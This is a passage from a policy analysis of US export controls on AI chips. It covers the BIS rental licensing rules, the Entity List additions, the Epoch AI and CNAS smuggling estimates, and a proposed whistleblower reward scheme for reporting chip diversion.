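| From 19 November 2026 | Chips for a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to such customers need a licence, and existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get one | Still needs a licence |
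| From 23 November 2026 | Supplying Megaspeed with any item under US export rules also needs a licence | BIS presumes it will refuse |

The legality of the earliest rentals is still disputed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the November rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions. A verifier who found that Apex had rented 30,000 chips in 2025 would not necessarily have found a violation. The same rental in March 2027 without a licence would be much harder to defend.

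BIS added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The listing restricts future supplies to these companies but does not remove the chips they already have.

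More location checks would add nothing here. An audit of which customers received which chips would help a great deal when the customer is as large and as openly connected to China as Apex, because even the provider's ordinary contracts would reveal it. BIS would also need the terms of the deal, including who owns the machines when the contract ends and who controls access to them. If a front company signs the contract, the auditor has to find out who funds that company, and bank records may be the only evidence beyond what the provider holds.

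Customers can also divide their work among many small rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted suggested that if a customer could split a job over about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. That would reduce the November rule's threshold to 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H200s (fewer than ten servers). The lower threshold would help BIS catch more divided rentals, but providers would have to examine far more universities and start-ups, and perhaps compare their payments and working patterns.

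### How much smuggling nobody sees

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

One Epoch AI estimate starts from known and alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. Its median for that share is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%).

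This division produces most of the uncertainty. Suppose that half of the alleged total, 150,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detected share could account for nearly all of the spread. That share can't be measured directly from the cases themselves, because a new indictment might mean that investigators are catching more of the smuggling or that there is more of it. Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be easier than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible,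 but chip smuggling differs from tax evasion, and the true share could well lie outside Epoch AI's range for it.

The known cases are uncertain too. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Epoch AI treated them as separate, but they may overlap, because the December 2026 indictment alleges that the Super Micro group diverted some servers on Megaspeed's behalf.

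In the other calculation, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers arrange to smuggle without a vendor. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors and about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The calculation gives a median total of 700,000 chips for the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the two calculations narrows the final interval, but it would not correct a mistake that affected both.

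The CNAS estimate for 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated the shell-company and cloud-company routes many times, varying the assumed number of companies and the size of their orders. As a rough cross-check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stated quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

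Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is about 169,000 chips. Its agreement with the CNAS estimate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and their sales that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the resale market, Epoch AI's estimate is probably wrong in the same direction.

Neither estimate includes remote use. A Chinese company renting 30,000 chips in Malaysia adds nothing to either total, even though it may get as much computing from them as from smuggled chips.

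A random sample from a registry could narrow the range much more than another newspaper investigation, because BIS would no longer have to guess how much diversion it had missed. If BIS checked 1,000 chips out of 10 million and could not find 30, the missing share would probably be between 2% and 4%, or 200,000 to 400,000 chips. That is a twofold range, compared with the eightfold range in the table. Some of those chips would have been lost or broken rather than smuggled, and chips outside the registry would still be uncounted.

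### Rewards for insiders

An employee may know that servers left at night, or that a customer's real owner is a Chinese company, even when this appears in no record that inspectors see. In the Super Micro case, colleagues allegedly got the compliance staff's holds on shipments removed, and a reward might have persuaded one of those staff to report it to BIS.

In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay such rewards. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, people whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Informants would also get confidentiality and protection against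 retaliation. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed the House's approval, and it was not among the three chip bills that Bloomberg reported were in December's defence package.

The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has paid informants over $2.2 billion since 2011. Awards are also 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, so CNAS infers that informants helped the SEC collect between $7 billion and $22 billion. The figures show that the programme attracts valuable information, but they don't measure how much extra money it brought in, because the SEC might have collected some of the penalties without informants.

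Rewards would probably work best at companies with money the US government can collect. A fine the size of Cadence's $140 million settlement could bring an informant $14 million to $42 million. An employee of a shell company in Bangkok could expect little, because the company may have nothing left to seize by the time BIS fines it. US protection against retaliation may also do little for somebody working in Malaysia or China. The scheme would be more attractive to these people if it paid a modest fixed sum for information that leads inspectors to diverted chips, even if nobody pays a fine.

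BIS would also need staff to follow up the reports. The bill provides no new money and funds the programme from fines, which may come in years after the first tips. BIS lost track of overdue checks in China and could struggle to meet a 60-day deadline, especially if the prospect of large rewards attracted many weak reports.

A specific tip would make the other checks much more effective. Suppose a technician reports that 40 of the 1,250 servers in a hall left in March and gives their positions in the racks. A random check of ten servers would have about a 28% chance of including at least one of the 40. With the technician's list, an inspector could go straight to those racks, ask for the serial numbers in the inventory, and test whatever was there.
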